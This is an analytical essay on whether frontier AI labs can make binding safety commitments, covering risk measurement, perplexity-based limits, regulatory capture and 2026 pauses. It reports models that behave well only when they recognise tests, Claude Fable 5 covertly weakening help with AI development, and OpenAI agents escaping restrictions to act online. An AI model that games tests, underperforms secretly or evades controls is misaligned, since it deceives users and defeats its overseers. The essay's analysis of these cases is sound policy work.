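Biology was Anthropic's main example of a "zone of ambiguity". While models were failing its quick tests, Anthropic could rule out the danger in a few hours, because a model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses can't do much to help someone grow one. By 2026 its models passed most of these tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. It couldn't argue convincingly that the risk was high either, because people who know the theory often fail in the laboratory,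 and a written test doesn't measure whether a model can help them succeed there.

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The 153 participants attempted tasks similar to those needed to build a virus. About 5% of those who could use language models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet. On a typical single task, the researchers' best estimate was that the models made success 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.6. The models might therefore have somewhat reduced novices' chance of success or more than doubled it.

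Part of Anthropic's difficulty came from its own wording. Version 2.2 asked whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training, and no experiment can settle what "significantly" means. Anthropic could have written that the threshold is crossed when a model doubles novices' success rate in a specified trial. That would have been clearer, but the evidence would still be inconclusive because a range of 0.74 to 2.6 includes 2. A larger trial would narrow the range but take longer, and Anthropic complained that more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

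### What a thousand clean tests prove

Testers can show that a model is able to do something dangerous by getting it to do it once, but to show that it can't, they have to rule out every prompt, tool and method they haven't tried. If a model fails to help with an attack, it may be incapable of helping, the testers may have asked badly, or a safeguard may have worked this time but won't the next.

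Tests that find no failures can only put an upper limit on how often a model's safeguards fail. Suppose the safeguards fail on a fraction p of dangerous requests, and testers make n independent attempts. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate they can't exclude with 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. This is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

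After 1,000 tests without a failure, testers can say only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, a model that gets 10,000 dangerous requests a day would fail 30 times a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers need about three million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million tests in total if one fails.

A rare failure is also easy to miss. If a model fails an average of once in 10,000 uses, a set of 1,000 tests has only about a 10% chance of finding the failure. The model would probably pass every test but still fail every day once it is on sale.

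Even these figures assume that each test is independent and resembles real use. Testers often write a few attacks and vary the wording. If 1,000 prompts are 20 ideas in different words, the testers may have learned little more than they would from 20 tests, and 20 tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 14%. Real attackers are also more likely to cause a failure than random prompts are, because they keep trying until something works and then share it.

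The model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Recent models are increasingly able to tell safety tests from other tasks, often because something about the setting looks fake. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves 1% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 99% of tests, only about 10 of the 1,000 can reveal the misbehaviour, and the testers have a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If it recognises every test, even three million tests will not reveal it.

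This is the strongest part of the measurement argument, and it is a real obstacle to any promise not to release a model until the lab has shown it to be safe. It is less of an obstacle to a promise to stop when testers find a specified danger, because a single finding is enough to trigger that promise. But a lab can avoid the trigger by not testing thoroughly.

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

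When Amodei called in September for the field to slow down, he did not specify how to measure its speed, as KIberblick pointed out in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested an answer in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), proposing that labs use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

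Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Researchers also call the log-perplexity the cross-entropy loss or, when they measure it before any later training, the pretraining loss.

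If a model gives the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, its log-perplexity is about 1.04 and its perplexity is about 2.8. Its average uncertainty is therefore equivalent to a choice among about 2.8 equally likely options. A better model that gave every token a probability of 0.5 would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

OpenAI's figures happen to cover much the same range. On a set of the company's internal source code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model that scored about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70.

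These figures suggest labs have little time to agree on a limit. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the older pace, a lab would need roughly three years to get from 0.76 to the range Pachocki described, compared with about five or six months at the newer pace.

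Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" until they are much better at understanding and monitoring their models. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki's examples of such progress include a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. The labs would therefore have to measure both how capable a model is and how well people can monitor it. Perplexity helps measure only capability, and there is no comparable score for monitoring.

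He gave no figure for the first limit, and neither did Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, when they took up the idea on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post also left out who would check compliance and what would happen to a lab that cheated.

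OpenAI's proposal puts no number on its limit, and a lab gives up nothing by supporting a limit without one. The proposal will become a commitment only when someone names a figure that OpenAI's next model might reach. Still, it would be unfair to expect a finished treaty from a blog post, and publishing the scores did put OpenAI at some disadvantage, since rivals can now see how far along it is.

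### Can one score be compared between labs?

Perplexity depends on how a lab splits text into tokens. Suppose two models each give a 100-character passage a probability of e⁻⁴⁰, so they predict it equally well. If one model splits the passage into 25 tokens, its log-perplexity is 40/25 = 1.6. If the other splits it into 20 tokens, its log-perplexity is 40/20 = 2.0, which looks worse. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives both a score of 0.4. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, lists tokens and training data among the reasons that scores are hard to compare across labs. It also mentions a worry that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change in how the company splits text.

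The choice of text also matters. Smith, Richardson and Dodge (2023) helped build a benchmark that measures perplexity separately on 546 kinds of English text and computer code, so researchers don't have to assume that a score on one kind applies to the others. OpenAI measured performance only on its own code. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models train more heavily on code, which could make progress look faster than it was.

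This problem seems fixable. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared 19 open-weight models using a measure that doesn't depend on tokens. Scores on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix were closely correlated, though scores on individual sets of text sometimes diverged. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) thought that a reasonable third party could fairly easily assemble a shared set of texts for testing every lab's models.

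Deciding which score is dangerous is much harder. Labs can forecast a model's perplexity quite well before training it, but that is different from forecasting what the model will be able to do. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote of OpenAI's chart that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted" which abilities would appear at which level.

Specific abilities have been hard to predict from scale, and Schaeffer and Koyejo (2024) traced part of the problem to how tests turn a model's probabilities into scores. A model gets a multiple-choice question right only if it rates the correct answer above every wrong option, so the result also depends on how it rates those particular wrong options. A model can therefore get steadily better at predicting text while its test scores stay flat and then jump. A limit at 0.70 would have to rest on a guess about what lies just beyond it, or on a general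 wish to slow down.

### Kaplan's objections

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and welcomed Pachocki's contribution, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that loss measures a model at the end of pretraining, when it has learned to predict text, and so leaves out the effects of the reinforcement learning that follows. In that stage a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, and much of the recent progress has come from it.

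Kaplan made the point with OpenAI's losses and scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Faisal gives the figures. o1 and o3 were OpenAI's early reasoning models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

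If the labs had agreed on a limit of 0.89, OpenAI would have had to hold back GPT-4.5 but could have released o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

Kaplan concluded that a model's loss is a rough guide to the least it can do, but not to the most. A model with a very low loss is almost certainly capable, but one with a higher loss may be too. This is a problem for a safety limit based on loss, which is supposed to guarantee that the models it permits aren't too powerful.

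A limit on loss might also change how labs train. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Kaplan's concern that labs could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and use the waiting time to find better pretraining methods. Larsen and colleagues worried that someone could steal this unused research, or that a lab could use all of it at once when the limit was lifted, and AI would then advance faster than if there had been no limit.

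A lab could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never outputs the letter Z assigns zero probability to any token containing it. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the model's perplexity is infinite, even though it may be very capable otherwise. An auditor would notice that trick immediately, but subtler versions would be harder to catch. It may also be unclear whether some changes, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, count as cheating.

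Ivanov's estimate helps show how much these objections matter. Among his 19 models, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year when he held perplexity constant. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the progress would have continued under a cap on perplexity. The range is wide, from 35% to 75%, and Ivanov wasn't sure the result applies to the leading labs' private models. If it does, a cap could at most roughly halve the pace of progress, and would probably slow it by less, since labs would move people and chips to work the cap didn't restrict.

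Half speed is still a large change. Larsen and colleagues took objections like Kaplan's seriously, and even thought that further training might be enough to turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. They still favoured the cap, as long as a reasonable third party judged compliance, because the labs could add other limits later. That seems right if the alternative is no limit, but labs would be wrong to treat a cap on perplexity as a substitute for limits on what their finished models can do.

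Kaplan would instead track three things: a capability score for finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also have outside auditors work inside the labs to check the figures. Together, these measures track the danger more closely than loss does, but they are harder to put into a contract. A model always has the same loss on the same text, whereas the result of a monitor-evasion test depends on the testers' skill and whether the model is trying.

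### Do limits have to wait for the science?

Critics of the measurement argument say that if nobody can tell how dangerous a model is, that is a reason to set the limit lower. Deepika Raman and colleagues, in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), advised developers to build a margin of safety into their thresholds for this reason.

An imprecise estimate of risk can be enough to decide whether to delay a model's release. Suppose, for illustration, that a delay costs $500 million and gives the lab time to fix any problem, while releasing a dangerous model would do $100 billion of damage. The delay is worth its cost if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 0.5%. If tests put that chance between 1% and 20%, delay is justified because the whole range is above 0.5%. If they put it between 0.01% and 5%, the answer depends on where in the range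 the true figure lies, and better measurement would be worth paying for.

Anthropic has acted on this reasoning. In May 2025 it applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that it did. The case shows that a lab can follow a threshold it can't measure precisely. But Anthropic could keep selling the model with the safeguards in place, so the precaution was a fairly small sacrifice, far smaller than a pause would have been. Anthropic also argued in its version 3.0 post that uncertain evidence is enough to justify its own precautions but makes a weak case for getting the rest of the industry to act.

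Critics also point out that other industries, such as nuclear power, accepted limits before their science was settled. The US Atomic Energy Commission began licensing commercial reactors in the 1950s, when it had no reliable estimate of how often a reactor core would melt. It made designers show that a plant could survive a fixed list of accidents, including a break in the largest cooling pipe. The first thorough study of the probabilities came in 1975. Reviewers later found that the study greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, withdrew its support for the study's summary. The new agency did not adopt numerical safety goals until 1986, about thirty years after licensing began.

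So regulators refused licences for decades without knowing the probability of a disaster. But this history also gives the labs' argument some support. The rules had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but in March 1979 the reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted after a small leak that its operators misunderstood. Limits set before the risks are understood may likewise guard against the wrong accident. Nuclear regulators could also rely on physics that engineers understood well, and nothing similar exists for predicting what a language model will do.

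Aviation engineers can support a safety limit that is too strict to test directly. American guidance says that failures that would destroy an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, testing that directly would take three billion hours without such a failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours.

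No one can yet divide a language model into parts with known failure rates, so labs can't borrow this method. They could borrow aviation's approach to software, which engineers can't assign a failure rate either. Regulators require manufacturers to follow a strict process of design, review and testing instead of asking for a failure rate, and the process is more demanding when a failure would have more serious consequences.

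Many of the promises that outside groups want are of this kind and need no exact threshold. A lab can bind itself to run a stated set of tests before every release, publish the results, report serious incidents within days and let an auditor see what its own staff see. The state of the science may affect how useful these duties are, but it doesn't prevent a lab from performing them or an outsider from checking that it has. Some limits on development don't need an exact threshold either. Amodei has proposed that labs wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research. An auditor with access to the lab's records could check that it had waited.

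A lab could even accept a veto over its releases without agreeing to a numerical limit. It would promise not to release a model until an outside body had judged the safeguards adequate on the evidence then available. If that body had no written standard, lawyers and engineers could fairly object that the lab couldn't plan around its decisions or show that one was arbitrary. Requiring the body to meet a deadline, give written reasons and allow appeals would address most of that objection, and none of these requirements depends on knowing the exact score at which a model becomes dangerous.

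## The sceptics' case: the stated reasons serve commercial interests

None of the four arguments rules out every promise that outside groups want, so sceptics suspect that the labs' reasons are a cover for commercial interests. Sceptics who want more restraint think the labs talk about obstacles to avoid being bound, while those who want less restraint think the labs talk about danger to get rules that smaller rivals can't afford.

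### The charge of pretext

Five days after Amodei's essay of 12 September, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial incentives push AI companies into a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic is currently winning that race. Karpf thinks Amodei's fears are genuine but come second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". He also thinks Amodei's proposals "all benefit Anthropic" and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause promise in February gives that prediction some support.

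Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf answers that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, given that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn that much from the people who fund Anthropic aren't independent, while those who earn a fifth of it will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf is right about these incentives, but his objection is to voluntary oversight. Amodei says he wants the government to require such testing across the industry, so Karpf's argument is a good reason to pass a law but weak evidence that Amodei is trying to avoid one.

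The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, objects to the industry's portrayal of AI as a race with China. That portrayal makes any restraint on an American company look unpatriotic, like blocking the Apollo programme. The institute argues that promoting national monopolies doesn't necessarily make a country more competitive. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied how large AI companies influence their regulators and found that the national interest was among the most common justifications, along with red tape and stifled innovation. Companies may repeat an argument because they believe it, so this finding is better evidence that they find the argument useful than that they are insincere.

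A harder accusation to answer is that the labs help to create the pressure they complain about. Each lab that speeds up gives its rivals a reason to do the same, and can then cite their speed as the reason it can't slow down. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's registration statement, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve itself, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Yet Amodei has proposed speed limits on the same kind of research. Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about twelve years' revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic can pay for that only by growing very fast. It would probably struggle to slow down, but partly because of contracts it chose to sign.

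The competition argument can still be true, because labs in a prisoner's dilemma put pressure on each other. The fairer complaint is that labs that know they are in a prisoner's dilemma should be using their money and influence to get everyone out of it.

### What the labs stand to gain

On 20 November Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed its share offering. It sold more shares than it first priced, bringing the public sale to $93.5 billion. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion privately. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. Its revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. At that valuation, a slowdown that took a tenth off the share price would cost shareholders $150 billion.

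Most of the seven private buyers sell chips or computing power, so they gain as suppliers as well as investors when Anthropic builds faster. But their shares carry no votes. Under the structure described in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally chooses a majority of the board. Anthropic therefore can't easily blame outside shareholders if it races. The founders could accept a lower share price, though it would cost them a great deal of their own money.

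AI developers, executives and investors also gave more than $180 million to political groups before the November midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Some of the money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, and some to groups that don't disclose their donors. The total is about what Anthropic earned per day in the third quarter, so even a small chance of more favourable rules could justify the expense.

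However, the money went to opposing sides. The table draws on Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and on Sledge (2026), who analysed federal election records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Large donors | The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife | Amodei ($1 million); Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit but barred it from using the money on elections |
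| Aim | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Race for New York's 12th District | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

Bores co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. He lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the issue. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across all congressional races.

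Brockman's donations are the best evidence here for the charge that the stated reasons are a pretext. In November he and Altman called for limits on how capable AI may become. During the election season, he had been a major donor to a network that wants light regulation and campaigned against an author of a state safety law. The donations could have innocent explanations, since the money was his own rather than OpenAI's, he may want strict national rules but dislike state ones, and he may have changed his mind. Still, a lab's claim that only government can solve the problem is less convincing when its president helps fund opponents of regulation.

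Anthropic funded the side that wants tighter rules. This counts against the idea that it only pretends to want them, but critics who suspect the company of writing rules for its own benefit would also expect it to fund that side.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a leading company shapes the rules to protect itself from competitors. David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's AI adviser, accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of attempting this by using fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Sacks predicts that such rules would create "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", while China carried on without them (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). He also thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize".

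In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, describes how capture might work. He argues that only rich companies could afford mandatory independent tests, and that a start-up with ten people couldn't staff a compliance department. Freely downloadable models would disappear, and businesses that had relied on them would have to buy access from a company like Anthropic. Miller compares this to brand-name drug makers designing the approval process for generics. He also cites Amodei's support for export controls on chips, but this is weak evidence for the charge, since the controls don't burden American start-ups and Miller himself argues that they have strengthened China's chip industry.

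How far Miller is right about costs depends on which companies are exempt. Suppose tests and audits cost every developer $20 million a year. A lab with $60 billion in revenue would spend 0.03% of it, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 40% and might have to close. If the rule applied only above $500 million in revenue, as California's requirements for large developers do, the start-up would pay nothing. But a challenger that had just passed $500 million would pay 4% of its revenue, about 120 times the leader's share. The exemption therefore protects small companies but leaves the leader some advantage over the mid-sized ones that are more likely to catch it.

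Rules can also help established companies by keeping prices up. *OPEC for Tokens?* (2026), a newsletter essay, compares a requirement for approval before release to an oil cartel's production quota, because slowing the arrival of better and cheaper AI supports the price of the AI already on sale. The essay estimates that the price of a given level of ability fell about fiftyfold a year for three years, but only about 6% in 2026 by the time of writing. Chip rental prices were also rising, which could explain much of the change without any conspiracy. A lab with its own new model waiting for approval also loses from the delay.

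The best evidence for the capture charge came in June 2026, when Anthropic's safety report for its new model, Claude Fable 5, disclosed that the model would deliberately give weaker help with frontier AI development without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". He wrote that it greatly raised the status of the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere.

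Anthropic said the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic and was meant to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. It apologised within a day and promised to make the restriction visible, but not to remove it, so Howard's objection still stands. Either a real fear of careless developers or a wish to stay ahead of them could explain a rule that applied only to outsiders. Ball said only that the policy strengthened the argument, which falls short of a verdict on the labs' motives.

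### The labs' reply

Amodei replies that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. He says many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or apply only to the most capable models. He agrees that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but attributes this to the cost of computing. Kahn mostly takes his side, noting that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. The far higher cost of opening a frontier lab helps Amodei's case, because chip prices already keep out nearly everyone, leaving few competitors for rules to exclude.

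The labs can also say they have asked for rules that would bind them. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis each called in writing for outside testing of frontier models before release, and for a body that could limit access to dangerous ones. The New Republic quotes Amodei as wanting the government to be able to "block or deter deployment". Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would certify companies and countries and use access to models and markets to make them comply. OpenAI had already published a blueprint for federal rules on 2 June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines that blueprint provision by provision.

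These requests are evidence against the charge of pretext, because a company that only wanted to avoid binding rules would be taking a risk by asking for an agency that could block its products. That risk was reduced, however, by the Trump administration's public support for deregulation at the time. The requests are weaker evidence against the charge of regulatory capture. As Axios points out, the three companies already have the lawyers and technical staff to get through a complex certification process, and start-ups don't.

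### Why a motive doesn't refute a reason

A lab could gain billions from the belief that pausing alone is futile, and that belief could still be true. Smoke alarm makers likewise profit when the law requires an alarm in every home, but house fires are still deadly. If a financial motive were enough to refute an argument, it would also refute the arguments of Sacks and Andreessen, since venture investors do well when start-ups face few rules.

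A commercial motive makes a lab's word weaker evidence. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab which paused alone would lose its place to rivals. Suppose also that any lab would say so 95% of the time if it were true. A lab with nothing to gain might say it only 10% of the time if it were false, so hearing it from that lab should raise the observer's estimate to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. A lab that profits from being believed might say it 80% of the time even if it were false, so hearing it from that lab should raise the estimate only to about 54%.

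The sceptics are right that the labs' statements prove little, but the estimate never falls below 50%, because exposing a commercial motive removes most of the evidence a statement provided without adding evidence against it. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, similarly advised considering Amodei's views with "healthy skepticism" because of his financial stake. Better evidence has to come from things the labs would do differently if their reasons were untrue or insincere.

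### Two tests

If competition is the real obstacle, a lab that delays a model or withholds it from some customers when its rivals don't should visibly lose sales, market share or investors' confidence, relative to what it could otherwise have expected. The loss should also appear quickly. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted in June, Ball argued that competition reduces margins within a few months of a model's release, so every week of delay shortens the profitable period. If a model would lead for sixteen weeks before a rival replaced it, a four-week delay would use up a quarter of its lead.

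Past delays may lead this test to understate the cost of a binding promise, because labs choose when to hold back and will usually do so when it costs them little. A binding promise would also apply when delay costs the most. A short delay may cost almost nothing even if a year's pause would ruin the company. A heavy cost would show that the obstacle is real, but not that the lab is sincere, since a lab that cared only about profit would also want to avoid that cost.

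Labs' sincerity has to be tested differently, by whether they support measures that would remove the obstacles they cite. Their support is evidence of sincerity only if the measure is against their commercial interests, because a lab would back a measure that helped it commercially whether or not it was sincere.

| Obstacle | Measure that would remove it | Support that would prove little |
|---|---|---|
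| Competition | A law or enforceable agreement that binds every close rival | Praise for slowing down, with no limit or date |
| Antitrust | A narrow waiver, or a statute that requires the pause | A request for a broad exemption |
| Liability | One named enforcer and a fixed payment for each breach | A request for immunity with no duties attached |
| Measurement | Full access for independent testers, and duties that need no exact threshold | Money for research while every limit waits |

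A lab's response to rules that burden the leaders most is especially informative, because it also helps to distinguish sincere support for regulation from an attempt at regulatory capture. A leading lab that wanted to shut out rivals might welcome expensive tests for everyone, but it would have little reason to support a limit on the pace of development that applied only at the frontier. Opposing a particular bill does not prove bad faith, since the bill may be badly drafted. A lab that objects to the drafting can show that its objection is sincere by proposing a version that would bind it just as firmly.

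## How much does holding back alone cost? The record of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both held back in 2026 without a binding agreement, so their experience can be used to test the competition argument. Anthropic delayed selling a model but kept developing new ones, while OpenAI stopped some of its training but kept selling.

### Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general sale because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software first. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

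Ordinary customers therefore waited about two months after the April announcement. Amodei probably got his figure of four months by counting from when the company first had a working model.

Anthropic gave up part of a real lead. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If Anthropic's rivals were on the trend, a four-month delay used up more than half of that lead. In *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) reported on 7 August, two months after Fable 5 went on sale, that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, has critical hacking ability, the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework.

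Anthropic's revenue shows no obvious damage. The company took in slightly more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the whole first half. But growth this fast would hide almost any loss. The nine-month total was about thirteen times the previous year's, or roughly 24% growth a month. At that rate, a company that lost 5% of its revenue would recover it in about a week.

The restriction does not seem to have slowed Anthropic's research either. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic announced alongside Fable 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally beat an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. Anthropic had therefore built a better model while the public was still waiting for the earlier one. If it had promised to pause training, it would have lost that progress as well as the sales.

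### OpenAI pauses training twice

In July and again in September, OpenAI models under test got past their restrictions and took unauthorised actions on the internet. OpenAI responded each time by pausing some of its training.

Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that the first pause began in late July and lasted two weeks. It covered reinforcement learning for the latest models meant for release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, though smaller runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the July incident and the early evidence about Astra.

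OpenAI announced all this only on 18 August, when the two weeks were probably over. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the company did not answer questions about when the slowdown had begun. Rivals who didn't know about the pause could neither join it nor take advantage of it. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) quotes Altman as writing that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". That is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the competition argument, in which acting alone achieves nothing.

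The second pause was broader. On 25 September OpenAI said it had suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the suspension at 11 days, evidently counting from the incident on 20 September. Four days after announcing the suspension, OpenAI still released a new model that it rated critical for cybersecurity risk, as Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) pointed out.

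The two pauses took up about 25 of the 73 days between 20 July, when OpenAI discovered the first incident, and 1 October. Losing a third of that time is a serious interruption for a company in a race, and the largest run waited longer than two weeks. But OpenAI spent some of the time on security work, much of which it would probably have had to do eventually. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved training into offline environments and used its strongest models to attack its own defences. The models found several flaws, which OpenAI fixed.

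The pauses gave OpenAI's customers little reason to leave, since its products stayed on sale. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 around the start of September, between the two pauses, but to release it that soon, Anthropic must have been preparing it before OpenAI announced the first pause.

The larger cost may have been financial. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported in mid-September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Two months later, Anthropic's offering brought in more than $90 billion. If OpenAI needed that much money for chips, the postponement could hurt it more than going 25 days without training. But the incidents had also made it a bad time to sell shares. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

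Those incidents also make the pauses a poor test of the competition argument, which is about a lab that gives up an advantage to protect other people. OpenAI was also protecting itself. Another escape could have brought lawsuits, a government order or the loss of many customers, so a purely self-interested company might also have paused.

OpenAI has since accepted a more lasting constraint. Altman said in September that the company now writes "explicit safety cases", or documented arguments that the risks are under control, before training runs that it expects to increase capability significantly. He thought older safety frameworks had focused too much on finished models (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow down AI*). Requiring a safety case could delay a run whenever staff can't make a convincing one, but OpenAI decides what counts as convincing.

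### Outside evaluators move in

In his 12 September essay asking for an antitrust waiver, Amodei also made a promise that didn't require one. He wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Within a week, a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had set conditions for both companies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

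Anthropic announced its first placement about a month after the promise, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI took about two months and published its plans in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table also draws on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

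| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| Evaluators | METR; also SecureBio and Accenture | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Size or length | Six METR staff in Anthropic's offices | Six Apollo staff for four months; Transluce for six weeks |
| Access | "Employee-like" for METR | Set separately for each assessment |
| Redaction | Anthropic may remove non-public information; METR may say that it did | OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

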